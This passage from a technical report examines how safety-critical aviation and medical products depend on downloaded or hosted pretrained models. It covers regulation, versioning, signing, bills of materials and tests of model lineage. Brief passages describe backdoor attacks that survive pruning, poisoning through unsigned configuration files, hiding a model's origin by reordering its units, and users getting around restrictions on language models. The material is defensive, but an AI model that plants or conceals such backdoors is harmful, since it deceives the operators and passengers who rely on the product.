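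Suppliers also change models after releasing them. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues, 2024) studied 52,227 language models and found 148 naming practices. Hugging Face has no official version numbers, so suppliers put versions in the names. Neither the name nor the documentation reflected 40.87% of the changes to weight files. A team that downloads a model by the same name twice, a month apart, may therefore get two models that behave differently.

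Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository, so a buyer can request one exact commit instead of the latest files. That commit becomes unavailable if the owner deletes the repository. In August 2024, the video-generation company Runway deleted its repositories on the site. One of them held a widely used copy of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5, and programs that fetched it by name stopped working until their developers found another copy.

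The supplier may have built its model from another supplier's, since many published models derive from other models. *modelDNA* (2026) counts nearly three million repositories on Hugging Face and notes that the field for naming a model's parent is optional and unverified. It cites an earlier measurement in which more than 60% of models had no documented parent. Some of these have no parent because they were trained from random weights, but a buyer cannot tell which.

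*When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) surveyed 50 people who publish language models and 95 who reuse them about these gaps. Only 22% of the publishers said they fully documented more than 80% of their models, and about two thirds blamed time pressure. Few called the details proprietary, so a buyer who asks may well get an answer. Among the reusers, 31.4% had traced a model's history beyond its immediate parent, and 14.7% checked a base model by auditing it or inspecting its weights. Only about 5% of the invited reusers took part, so these percentages are rough.

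A well-documented model may still not run. *Bolo* (2026) tried popular Hugging Face models with the site's official example code, and many failed. For image classifiers, the most common problem was an import error, which usually means that a software package is missing. The runway team should run the downloaded model and archive the working environment before relying on the file.

Once a model is in a product, it tends to stay. *When AI Models Become Dependencies* (Banyongrakkul, Zahedi et al., 2026) compared successive releases of 323 open-source projects that reuse models. Models changed in 406 of 2,814 release-to-release steps, a third as often as ordinary software libraries. Projects mostly added models and seldom replaced them, so a product can depend for years on weights that their supplier has since replaced. Some developers added a second model just to check the first, because they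 had no better test.

### EASA's rules for reused models

EASA's 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, has a section on pretrained models. It treats commercial and open-source models alike. Objective RU-01 calls for an impact assessment before a developer builds such a model into a product. The runway team might complete the assessment as follows.

| Point in RU-01 | Finding for the downloaded image model |
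|---|---|
| Intended behaviour | Names objects in photographs; the detector has to locate corners |
| Operational design domain | None stated; mostly photographs taken on the ground |
| Performance | Published accuracy concerns object names, so it does not transfer |
| Technical documentation | A paper and a model card |
| Licence and legal limits | A label on the web page; the team has to find the full text |
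| Development level | No assurance process; the detector needs level C |

Filling in the licence row can take longer than expected. Jewitt and colleagues found that 95.8% of models labelled with one of three common permissive licences lacked the full licence text. These licences require anyone who redistributes the work to include that text and the copyright notice. The team should resolve any missing text with the supplier before putting the weights into a product it sells.

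RU-02 calls for a functional analysis to confirm that the model suits the component's requirements and architecture. RU-03 calls for the developer to analyse model functions that the product does not use and prepare to deactivate them.

EASA divides off-the-shelf models into two categories. A category 1 model still has to be converted into a deployed model. A category 2 model includes the deployed version, for example as a compiled library that the supplier has verified on a target platform. Fine-tuning falls under separate rules for transfer learning, which is the adaptation of a trained model to a new task.

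| Work | Category 1 | Category 2 | Transfer learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data to collect and prepare | Test set | Test set | Training, validation and test sets |
| Evidence about the training process | Supplier's documents, if sufficient | Supplier's documents, if sufficient | Developer's own |
| Tests of the trained model | Required | Not required | Required |
| Conversion for the aircraft | Developer | Already done | Developer |
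| Tests of the deployed model | Required | Required | Required |

In all three cases the configuration management objective, CM-01, also applies, with particular attention to the versions of the original model and its documents.

The runway detector falls under the transfer-learning rules, which apply nearly all the usual objectives to the new data and the new training run. RU-02 and RU-03 apply to the pretrained model. Read literally, the data objectives cover the team's 60,000 photographs but not the millions used to train the downloaded weights. If the team freezes the first 40 layers, about a third of the detector's weights come from the original training run, for which these rules require little direct evidence.

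Starting from a supplier's weights also affects the evidence that training is repeatable. If the team fine-tunes ten times with different seeds, the resulting detectors may be similar partly because they all started from the same file. Weights from another pretraining run might have led to detectors that fail on different photographs. The team could measure this by fine-tuning from three or four independently pretrained models of the same design, if suppliers have published them.

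The rules may change before the detector is ready for approval. EASA's November 2025 slides on its first regulatory proposal, NPA 2025-07, show some of the concept paper's objectives unchanged and others moved to different headings. For now, the team would have to agree with EASA on how RU-01 to RU-03 apply to its project.

### When the supplier's documents do not exist

If a developer uses an off-the-shelf model unchanged, EASA lets the supplier's documents count towards seven objectives, LM-03 to LM-08 and LM-11. These concern the training itself, including the training environment, the record of the training results, any pruning or quantisation, and the repeatability and stability of the process. If the documents are not good enough, the developer has to meet the objectives in the normal way.

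That fallback works for some of the seven. A buyer can run its own test set to estimate how well the model performs on new images, and it can often tell from the file whether the weights have been quantised. But it cannot show that training is repeatable, because it has neither the data nor the full recipe needed to repeat it. Retraining on other data would produce a different model.

EASA is more flexible about explainability (objective EXP-03). If the supplier's documents are insufficient for this objective, the developer may satisfy it by "other means". The rules for the training objectives do not contain this phrase, although the developer is more likely to be unable to meet them. Reverse engineering, which EASA accepts for some missing records, cannot recover the training data.

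Credit from documents therefore works best when the supplier sells to regulated industries and keeps proper records. A developer using a free model has to ask EASA to accept a substitute for the missing evidence, such as a larger set of fresh test approaches, or apply for a function where a lower assurance level removes some of the objectives. It could also fine-tune the model and move to the transfer-learning rules. If it did so only to avoid providing the missing evidence, the product would still retain most of the original function, so EASA would have good reason to ask about the original training as well.

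### Whether part of a network can be switched off

In ordinary airborne software, engineers can leave an unused function in the program if they show that it cannot run by accident. For example, a map display might contain a terrain mode that one customer did not buy. A setting controls whether that mode runs, and an engineer can read every path in the code that leads to it.

Some parts of a neural network are separate enough for this. The runway team has already deleted the final layer that named objects, so the detector can no longer output "dog". If the supplier's model had one half for images and another for text, the team could delete the text half. The difficulty lies in the layers that several functions share, as a network with two internal units, *h*₁ and *h*₂, shows:

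runway output = *h*₁ + 0.5·*h*₂

dog output = *h*₂ − *h*₁

Deleting the second formula removes the dog output, but both units have to stay because the runway output depends on them. If a furry texture raises *h*₂ by 2, the runway output still rises by 1. In a real network, thousands of units contribute to each output, and nobody has a list of what each one does.

The team can also look for units that output zero on all 60,000 of its photographs and delete them. This does not change any result on those photographs, except possibly through rounding. In 2018, Kang Liu and colleagues proposed combining such deletion with further training as a defence against backdoors. They also showed that an attacker who expects the deletion can place the backdoor in units that ordinary images use. Deleting zero-output units can also do harm, since some may respond to a rare kind of haze that the photographs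 do not include.

Suppliers and buyers of large language models mostly restrict unused abilities through instructions, further training or output filters. The weights behind those abilities remain in the model, and users have repeatedly found ways around the restrictions.

A developer can meet RU-03 for whole outputs and separable modules, but not for everything a network has learned. For the shared layers, the runway team could measure the old task's remaining influence by adding dogs, fences and other objects from that task to its test photographs and recording how far the predicted corners move. Small movements would be evidence of limited influence, but weaker than the proof engineers can give for a terrain mode controlled by a setting.

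### Medical devices and missing records

IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, allows for missing records through its category of software of unknown provenance (SOUP). SOUP is either generally available software that was not developed for the device or older software without adequate development records. A downloaded model fits the first description and usually the second.

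The standard requires the manufacturer to record the item's title, maker and exact version. Where a failure could injure someone, the manufacturer must also specify the functions and performance it needs from the item, specify the hardware and software the item requires, and check the supplier's published list of known faults. Its maintenance plan has to cover upgrades, fixes and obsolescence. The manufacturer does not have to reconstruct how the supplier worked, so safety depends on the manufacturer's own tests and on protective measures elsewhere in the device.

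This approach suits downloaded weights better than EASA's credit for documents, because a manufacturer can do most of the work alone. Its weak point is the fault list. For an ordinary library, the list might include a function that crashes on an empty file, and an engineer can check whether the device ever passes an empty file to that function. An image model's faults are mostly higher error rates on certain kinds of image, which the supplier may never have measured, so an empty list is weak evidence that the model has no faults.

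The FDA has long held that a manufacturer that uses off-the-shelf software remains responsible for the device's safety, even though it gives up control over the software's life cycle. In its 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the agency asks manufacturers that use a pretrained model to explain how they obtained the model and specify its pretraining dataset, which they may be able to name but not obtain.

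The problem is greater for devices built on foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The FDA discussed such devices at an advisory committee meeting in November 2024. In its background paper, the agency recognised that a manufacturer may know little about another company's training data and have little control over later changes to the model.

US quality rules incorporate ISO 13485, which requires, where applicable, a written agreement that a supplier will notify the manufacturer before changing a purchased product in ways that affect its specified requirements. A manufacturer can negotiate such an agreement with a company that sells it a model, but has no one to negotiate with over an anonymous free download.

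### What the AI Act obliges suppliers to provide

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the maker needs to comply with the Act. The requirement does not override trade secrets. It also does not apply to suppliers who offer a component to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

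Article 53 separately requires providers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on their models documentation covering the model's capabilities and limits, the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider curated that data. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from this requirement if they publish the weights, architecture and usage information, unless the model poses a systemic risk. Exempt providers must still publish a summary of the training content.

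| Supplied model | Written agreement, Article 25 | Documentation for builders, Article 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Paid, narrow | Yes | No |
| Free and open-source, narrow | No | No |
| Paid, general-purpose | Yes | Yes |
| Free and open-source, general-purpose, no systemic risk | Yes | No, apart from the public summary |

The runway team's image model most likely belongs in the second row. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, images or video. A network that only names objects does not qualify. The buyers who can most easily keep an exact copy of a model therefore often have the weakest claim to information about it.

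Even a buyer with a legal claim to information may get less than it needs. Standard Intelligence's *GPAI integration*, a compliance guide, points out that the company building the system bears all the high-risk duties, while the model's provider controls the information and has commercial reasons to withhold it. A description of data types and origins would help with an impact assessment but would not let anyone search for a wrong label or retrain the model.

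The two articles also take effect at different times. The rules on general-purpose models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), while Article 25 belongs to the postponed chapter on high-risk systems. Aviation rule-makers are not required to take Article 25 into account, so it does not apply directly to the runway detector. The developer of an AI-enabled medical device is more likely to benefit from it.

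### Models that stay on the supplier's servers

A hosted model runs on the supplier's computers, and the buyer's product sends it requests over the internet, so the buyer has no file to hash or archive. The runway detector's developers might use a hosted model to describe the weather in each photograph, though nobody would run the detector itself this way. A medical company might use one to draft radiology reports.

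The supplier can change the model that answers requests without changing its public name. Many suppliers therefore offer dated versions, known as snapshots, that are supposed to stay fixed. Snapshots can differ greatly. Lingjiao Chen and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% in the March version to 51% in the June version. But *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress* (2026) reports that only 14.0% of mentions of closed models in scientific papers specified an exact snapshot.

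Providers also retire snapshots. The same study found that 34.3% of papers using the major providers' closed models relied on at least one that the provider had shut down by June 2026. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) found an average gap of 546 days between a biomedical paper's publication and the retirement of a model it used. Models can disappear much sooner. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) finished its measurements on 11 June 2026, and ten of the 15 models it named were gone by 17 August.

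Kim (2026), in *When the Model Retires*, studied how retiring models affects the software that uses them. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, Anthropic promises at least 60 days, and some preview models get as little as two weeks. Kim matched changes in public GitHub projects to the official shutdown dates and estimated that developers made 82% of model switches after the old model had stopped working. The share was 13% when OpenAI gave one year's notice before shutting down an interface. Replacing that interface required more rewriting than changing models, which may itself have made developers plan ahead.

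Of the late switches that Kim's reviewers confirmed by hand, 40% were repairs to working products, and others concerned projects that may have had no users at the time, so a late switch did not always mean that a product had failed. More worrying for safety were the 14 of 180 confirmed switches in which the program had hidden the error, for example by returning an empty result. One program that identified dog breeds returned "Golden Retriever" every time.

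A forced change takes more work when the customer has fine-tuned a hosted model, because the fine-tuned version depends on the model that the supplier is retiring. In Kim's data, developers added a median of 693 lines of code when they moved fine-tuned applications, compared with six for applications that only sent text prompts. Only 11% of all the changes added any check or evaluation.

These notice periods are too short for a regulated product. If the maker of the radiology device needs three months to test a replacement and six more to get it approved, 60 days' notice leaves the device without an approved model for seven months. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its retired models, but that does not keep them available to customers. A hosted model is therefore a poor choice for a function that a device needs for years, though it is reasonable for an optional feature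 or for development work in which the team archives every answer.

### The buyer's options

**Training from random weights** removes the need for a supplier's weights. A lack of computing power is unlikely to prevent this for a model the size of the runway detector. Tran and Dang trained their detector, which has 25.9 million weights, from random values on three consumer graphics cards. However, they used COCO, a public collection of more than 100,000 varied photographs. The runway team has fewer and more repetitive images, so training this way would give it complete records but might make the detector fail more often in haze.

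**A fully open model** comes with its training data, code and settings. Several research groups publish language models this way. For images, the team could choose a network trained only on the standard ImageNet collection, about 1.3 million photographs, and archive them all in less space than its own data takes up. It could then search the photographs for fences or dogs, correct labels and repeat the pretraining. However, ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research, so an aircraft supplier would need legal advice before using the data or the weights. ImageNet also contains labelling errors. Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated in 2021 that at least 6% of the labels in its validation set were wrong.

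A contract can supply most of what a download lacks. Under an escrow agreement, a neutral agent holds the data, code and environment and releases them if the supplier goes out of business or ends support. Ravi and colleagues' difficulties with published training scripts suggest that an untested deposit would often be incomplete, so the buyer should have someone rebuild the model from it before relying on it. The contract should also require the supplier to report problems and let the buyer keep using old weights. The notice period for changes should be long enough for testing, approval and installation across the fleet, which could easily take a year. A small customer of a large AI company will have trouble getting such terms.

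**Freezing a local copy** is the cheapest option, and every buyer that has the file should do it, even if it also uses other options. The archive needs the weights, the code that loads them, a working environment, the licence text and the model card as of the download date. Software updates can change how an identical file behaves, so the team should check the environment as well as the weights. Dhekne's tool checks both at about 310 megabytes a second, so a 100-megabyte file takes about a third of a second.

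A frozen copy does not receive corrections. If the supplier discovers that thousands of its labels were wrong, the team will hear of it only if someone is looking. The team should therefore assign one engineer to check the supplier's page and published research at set intervals, and to open a problem report when something could affect the detector. Moving to corrected weights would mean fine-tuning again and treating the result as a new model.

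**Limiting the component's authority** reduces the harm from flaws that none of the other measures reveal. The runway detector only informs the crew, and a monitor could compare its corners with a navigation database. If the detector misplaces the runway on one approach in 1,000 and the monitor misses one such error in 100, a wrong picture stays on the display on one approach in 100,000:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

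This works only if the monitor still catches 99% of errors in the conditions where the detector fails. A navigation database does not depend on the camera or the pretrained weights, so haze and hidden associations should not affect it. But the database check cannot detect an error smaller than the uncertainty in the aircraft's position.

A frozen copy of the pretrained weights and an independent monitor are probably the most practical combination for the runway detector, unless detectors trained from random weights perform equally well. If the pretrained detectors are clearly better and the team wants to use them where the crew could not easily notice an error, a monitor and good test results may not be enough, in which case the team would need a supplier who can document the original training.

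## Checking where a set of weights came from

Even if the runway team freezes a copy of the image model, it may have downloaded the wrong file, or the supplier may have described the model falsely. Suppose the model's web page lists a university laboratory as the publisher, ImageNet as the training data and random weights as the starting point. If the laboratory signed the model, the team can check the publisher in seconds. It can investigate the starting point by comparing the weights with those of other models. The claim about the training data is much harder to check.

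| Method | What success establishes | What the team needs |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The files have not changed since a named party signed them | The signature and the signer's expected identity |
| Bill of materials | The supplier has declared certain components and datasets | The supplier's document |
| Ancestry test | Two models probably share an origin | Both sets of weights, or a way to run both models |
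| Proof of training | Particular data and code probably produced the weights | Training records or a cryptographic proof from the supplier |

### How model signing works

A hash on the model's web page gives little protection, because an attacker who can replace the model there can usually replace the hash too. A digital signature solves this problem. The publisher signs the file's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An attacker without the private key cannot produce a valid signature for a different file.

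Hugging Face lets publishers sign their uploads with keys they manage themselves, but fewer than 2% of models use this, according to Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*. They built a signing tool on Sigstore, an open-source service in which each key serves for one signing session. The laboratory would use it as follows:

1. An engineer logs in through an identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, and receives a token that confirms the engineer's identity.
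2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys.
3. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the token and issues a certificate linking the public key to that identity. The certificate typically expires after ten minutes.
4. The program hashes the model's files and signs the result with the private key, which the engineer then no longer needs.
5. The program sends the signature and certificate to a public log that accepts additions but no deletions or edits. The log returns a proof that it contains the new entry.
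6. The engineer publishes the signature, certificate and log proof alongside the model.

The runway team recomputes the hash, checks the signature and the log proof, and confirms that the certificate names the expected person or organisation. Because the log is a hash tree, a proof for a log of a million entries needs only about 20 hashes.

If someone steals the engineer's account and signs an altered model, the signature will be valid, but the laboratory can find the unfamiliar entry if it watches the log. Stolen accounts are a realistic concern, since researchers found 1,681 leaked Hugging Face access tokens in 2023. An attacker can also register a name that resembles the laboratory's and sign a malicious model under it, so the team should get the expected identity directly from the laboratory or from its published paper, not from the download page.

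Hashing takes almost all of the computing time. On a large server, Meiklejohn and colleagues hashed and signed a 30-gigabyte language model in 1.5 seconds and a 2.3-terabyte one in 32 minutes. Once the buyer has computed the hash, checking the signature takes about 6 milliseconds. The runway team's file is only 100 megabytes, so computing time is no obstacle.

### What a signature covers

A model usually consists of several files, and a signature on the weights alone leaves the others unprotected. For example, a configuration file might give the order of the colour channels. If someone swapped red and blue in that file, the network would compute different outputs from the same photograph, but the hash of the weights would still match. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that depends on unsigned files of this kind, and notes that signing and checking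 the whole release would prevent it.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presents a format that covers the whole release. Like the dataset manifest described earlier, it lists files and their hashes, with one signature over the list. The list can include datasets as well as weights and settings. A publisher can sign with Sigstore or with its own organisation's keys. Using its own keys may suit an avionics company that keeps its development network offline.

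NVIDIA already signs the models in its public catalogue with this format, but *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that checking the signatures during download is still a manual step. The runway team would have to add the check to its own procedure and reject any file that fails.

Any change to the weights, such as fine-tuning or conversion to 8-bit numbers, produces a new file that the laboratory's signature doesn't cover. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) calls this a "verifiability gap" in the supply of quantised language models. The team can close the gap for its own product by signing the fine-tuned weights, the model description and the compiled program, and recording which one it built from which.

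Even a complete set of valid signatures establishes only who the signers are and that what they signed has not changed. Meiklejohn and colleagues point out that signing a model does not show what the model does or how the publisher produced it.

### Checks before loading the file

Some model formats, such as the common Python format pickle, can run code while a program is loading them. A team that loads such a file before checking it may run an attacker's code.

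When a developer saves a model, Dhekne's Modelstamp writes a manifest with the file's size and SHA-256 hash, the Python version and the versions of certain packages. Before loading the model, it reads the manifest, checks the manifest's authentication code if there is one, compares the file's size and hash, and then compares the software environment. It refuses to load a file with the wrong hash, but by default it only warns about a changed package, so a safety team should set it to stop the load in that case too.

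The authentication code depends on a secret key that the sender and receiver share. Dhekne tried eight kinds of tampering, and the tool rejected four, including an altered model file and a replacement signed with an unknown key. It accepted the other four, as Dhekne had predicted:

- someone replaced both the model and an unsigned manifest;
- someone edited descriptive details in an unsigned manifest;
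- a holder of the shared key signed a different model;
- someone restored an older model with its original, valid manifest.

If release 1 of the runway detector had a dangerous fault, its manifest would pass the check even after the team had issued release 2. Load control therefore still has to make sure that the aircraft receives release 2.

Modelstamp also records only part of the environment. It tracks nine packages, mostly for statistics and decision trees, and none is a major deep-learning framework. It does not fully record graphics drivers or hardware. It reported the expected package changes in 14 trials, but it would not detect an update to the runway detector's training framework. The team would do better to compare the hash of its complete environment image. The team can also ask for the weights in a format such as safetensors, which stores numbers and descriptive text but no executable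 code.

### What a bill of materials declares

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that a company can find which of its products contain a faulty component. Two widely used formats, SPDX from the Linux Foundation and CycloneDX from the security organisation OWASP, have added fields for models and datasets. CycloneDX is also the international standard ECMA-424.

| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX 1.6 |
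|---|---|---|
| Model | Type, application domain, hyperparameters | Task, learning approach, architecture |
| Datasets | Size, collection process, sensors, noise, known bias | Contents, sensitive data, responsible parties |
| Origin | Links such as "trained on", "tested on" and "descendant of" | Lists of ancestors, descendants and variants |
| Performance | Metrics, decision thresholds, limitations | Metrics, technical limitations, trade-offs |
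| Files | Hashes | Hashes |

SPDX suits the runway team's photographs slightly better because it has a field for the sensor that collected the data. Either format can record that the detector was derived from the downloaded model. Most AI-specific fields are optional in both, so a valid document may contain very little about training.

Government guidance has been moving towards fuller records. In May 2025, security agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and New Zealand advised organisations to track the origin of AI training data and to use digital signatures for trusted revisions. That August, the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding a hash for each component to the minimum contents of a software bill of materials. Also in 2025, a G7 working group published a shared approach to bills of materials for AI.

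A bill of materials is still the supplier's own declaration. If the laboratory trained on ImageNet plus 200,000 photographs from an undocumented source, it could list only ImageNet, and no software that reads the document would detect the omission. Honest mistakes, such as copying the dataset entry from a previous version, are probably more common. The team can catch some of these by comparing the hash in the document with the hash of the file it downloaded, because a mismatch means the document describes another model.

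Maruseac and colleagues plan to add training data sources and other details to their signature format. A signed declaration would be more useful than an unsigned one because the laboratory could not later deny making it, although the declaration could still be false.

### Testing weights for a common ancestor

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in a popular public model, and the runway team wants to know whether its own base model derives from that model. The laboratory states on its page that training started from random weights. The team can test this claim without the laboratory's help if it has the weights of both models.

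The test relies on the order of the units in a layer, which is arbitrary. An engineer can reorder the units, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the network's output. If two networks started from separate random weights, there is no reason for unit 5 in one to resemble unit 5 in the other. Fine-tuning changes the units but normally leaves each one in its place.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turn this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the two models came from independent random starts. In the simplest version, a program measures the similarity of the two sets of weights, shuffles the units of one model, and measures again. After *T* shuffles it computes:

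*p* = (1 + number of shuffled copies at least as similar as the original) / (*T* + 1)

If none of 99 shuffled copies is as similar as the original, *p* is 0.01. Independent models would give a result this low about once in 100 comparisons. A team that compared its model with 1,000 unrelated ones should therefore expect about ten false alarms.

A second version gives much stronger evidence. It pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, then measures how closely the pairs follow the original order. For two unrelated layers of ten units, all ten pairs would be in order by chance only once in 3,628,800 cases (10!), and real layers have thousands of units.

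Zhu and colleagues tried their tests on 21 language models, which form 210 pairs. The second version gave all 69 related pairs a *p*-value below 10⁻³⁰⁷. It detected the connection even for a model fine-tuned on 750 billion word fragments, more than a third of the amount used to train the original.

Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can defeat these versions by reordering its units. The researchers therefore designed a third test that first aligns the units of the two models. It has no exact guarantee for its error rate, but it separated related from unrelated models in their trials. It also worked on pruned models. The researchers applied it to a language model that Meta had cut from 8 billion weights to 3 billion, and identified which layers of the larger model had probably supplied those of the smaller one.

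A positive result can mean either that one model is the parent of the other or that both descend from a third. Models trained on the same data can still give a negative result. Zhu and colleagues trained two models on the same text from different random starts, and the exact tests correctly treated them as independent. The tests would also treat a model as independent if its developer had trained it from random weights to imitate another model's outputs.

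These experiments used language models. The approach should also work on image networks, because the units in their layers can usually be reordered too, but the runway team would have to test it first on image models with known histories.

### A lineage test for image networks

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, tested image classifiers directly. Their method builds a third network from the suspected parent's initial weights, its final weights and the child's weights:

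third network = initial weights + parent's weights − child's weights

A third network represents what fine-tuning changed between the parent network and its child. The program feeds the same probe images to all three networks and scores how well the child and the third network together account for the parent's internal responses. The researchers trained the program on pairs of models whose relationship they knew.

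In families of 18-layer networks, scores peaked between 0.83 and 0.88 for a parent and child, between 0.54 and 0.57 for a grandparent and grandchild, and below about 0.2 for unrelated models. The method can therefore estimate how many rounds of fine-tuning separate two models, which the tests by Zhu and colleagues cannot do.

With a threshold of 0.3, the method found at least 98% of related pairs and wrongly matched at most 3% of unrelated ones. Removing 10% of the weights before fine-tuning barely affected these results. Detection was less reliable when the researchers trained a small, different network to copy a descendant's behaviour. The original model's accuracy was 90%. The method detected the relationship in 76% of cases when the copy's accuracy was 65%, but in only 36% when it was 49%.

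The runway team would have trouble using this method because it needs images from the suspected parent's training data and the parent's initial random weights, which suppliers rarely publish. The published error rates may also be too low for models that differ less clearly. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) notes that an earlier evaluation used small networks with relatively stark differences, and offers its collection as a harder test for lineage methods.

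### Comparing outputs instead of weights

A buyer cannot inspect a hosted model's weights but can compare its outputs with those of other models. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) test whether a suspect model derives from a candidate parent by comparing the next word each produces for a set of random prompts. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so the researchers measure the suspect's agreement with several control models too. They report a relationship only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the candidate parent than with any control.

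For example, a suspect might agree with the candidate parent on 1,200 of 3,000 prompts, or 40%, and with the closest control on 1,050, or 35%. The test divides the difference by its expected random variation:

*z* = (0.40 − 0.35) / √(2 × 0.375 × 0.625 / 3,000) = 4.0

A difference this large would occur by chance about three times in 100,000. The researchers normally allow a 5% risk of a chance result and divide that risk among the comparisons. With ten controls, the strictest threshold is 0.5%, and this example easily meets it.

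In trials on more than 600 language models, the method found 80–90% of true relationships, and 90–95% of the relationships it reported were real. On the more varied of two collections, going from 500 to 2,000 prompts raised the share of true relationships found from 56% to 77%, but the share of reported relationships that were real fell from 95% to 92%. With more prompts, the method also picked up resemblances that came from similar training data instead of shared weights.

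The controls matter even more. With only four controls chosen at random for the varied collection, fewer than 10% of reported relationships were real. If all the controls are general-purpose models, for instance, a medical model will look like the descendant of any other medical model.

| Test | Models | Related pairs found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues, exact tests | 21 language models | 69 of 69 | Set by the chosen threshold |
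| Shang and colleagues | Two families of image classifiers | 98–100% | 0–3% of unrelated pairs |
| Nikolić and colleagues | More than 600 language models | 80–90% | 5–10% of reported relationships |

Agreement between two image classifiers on ordinary photographs would be poor evidence that their weights share an origin, because two good classifiers agree whenever both are right. The runway team would need ambiguous images on which unrelated models usually differ. It would also have to test the downloaded model before replacing the final layer, because a detector's corner positions can't be compared with another model's object labels.

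Heavy fine-tuning can also cause an output test to identify the wrong parent. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) compared sets of pictures from image generators, including versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that developers had heavily retrained in a particular style and a merger of two of them. For these models, the closest match was Stable Diffusion 2.1 in 359 of 360 sets. The method found the right family but the wrong member, which is not precise enough when a defect affects only one version.

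### Replaying parts of the training run

None of the ancestry tests identifies the training data. In 2021 Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed proof of learning, in which the developer saves evidence during training. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes this evidence as a series of checkpoints, each with a list of the data used to reach it.

A verifier loads one checkpoint, trains on the listed data and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Because hardware can round differently, the verifier has to accept small differences:

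distance(replayed weights, recorded weights) ≤ tolerance

Replaying everything would take as much computation as the original training, so a verifier normally replays only a sample. Suppose a run of 30,000 steps has a checkpoint every 100 steps, which makes 300 segments. Replaying ten of them takes a thirtieth of the work. If the supplier falsified 30 segments, a random sample of ten would miss them all about 34% of the time. If it falsified only one, the sample would miss it 97% of the time. One segment with batches of 32 contains 3,200 images, which could be enough to plant a backdoor.

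Rui Zhang and colleagues in 2022, and Congyu Fang and colleagues in 2023, demonstrated a more basic weakness, which is that someone could construct records that passed verification without doing the claimed training. Part of the problem is that the tolerance lets through records that are only approximately right. Bit-exact training, as demonstrated by Donaghy and colleagues, would remove the need for a tolerance, but the verifier would still have to replay every segment to be sure that none contained other data.

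In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) added checks on the data. They define a proof of training data as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a set of weights. In one of their methods, the developer commits to a random seed in a way the verifier can check, which prevents the developer from trying many seeds and choosing a convenient one.

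Their other main check works because a model temporarily overfits to examples it has just seen. If a supplier lists 3,200 photographs for the latest segment, the checkpoint should have a slightly lower loss on them than on similar photographs it has not seen. If it does not, the supplier may not have used them. In experiments, these procedures caught every attack then known from proof-of-learning research.

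The runway team could not apply any of this to an ordinary download. The laboratory would have had to save the checkpoints during training, and the verifier would need the complete dataset. If the laboratory shared both, the team could also search the photographs for errors, which would be more useful for safety than the proof.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a developer publish a cryptographic commitment to its training set, a short value that fixes the contents without revealing them. The developer could later prove that a particular item was or was not in the set while keeping the other items secret. It could include the commitment in the model's bill of materials.

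The runway team could use such a commitment to check its test set by sending the laboratory the 6,000 test photographs and getting back a proof for each one. A system that compared exact files would miss cropped or resaved copies, as ordinary file hashes do. The commitment also would not show that the laboratory had trained on the whole committed set and nothing else.

A developer could use a zero-knowledge proof of training to show that a specified training procedure, applied to the committed data, produced the weights, without revealing the data to the verifier. Such proofs require a lot of computation because every calculation in training has to be translated into a form that the proof system can handle.

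In 2024 Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues demonstrated such a proof for an image network with 10 million weights. The proof was 1.63 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in 130 milliseconds. But producing it took about 15 minutes for each training step of 16 images. At that speed, 30,000 steps would take more than ten months. The runway detector has 2.5 times as many weights and uses batches twice as large, so if proving time grew in proportion to both, proving its fine-tuning run would take more than four years. Proving the laboratory's original run on millions of photographs would take much longer.

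Meiklejohn and colleagues concluded in 2025 that no proof system had yet scaled to large models while keeping proof sizes and running times reasonable. Faster systems may change this, but a developer choosing a base model today is unlikely to find one with a zero-knowledge proof of its training.

### Why a verified origin is not enough

If the laboratory had signed its model, supplied a full bill of materials and somehow proved that ImageNet and the published code produced these exact weights, the runway team would know the model's history for certain. But ImageNet would still have wrong labels and few photographs taken from an approaching aircraft, and the network could still react to the pattern of a chain-link fence.

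Whether data is suitable depends on the task. Images that suit a wildlife camera might be a poor starting point for a runway detector in haze. To judge suitability, the team has to check the images against its own requirements, or fine-tune the model and test the detector in haze. A zero-knowledge proof would not help the team check the images, because it is meant to keep them hidden.

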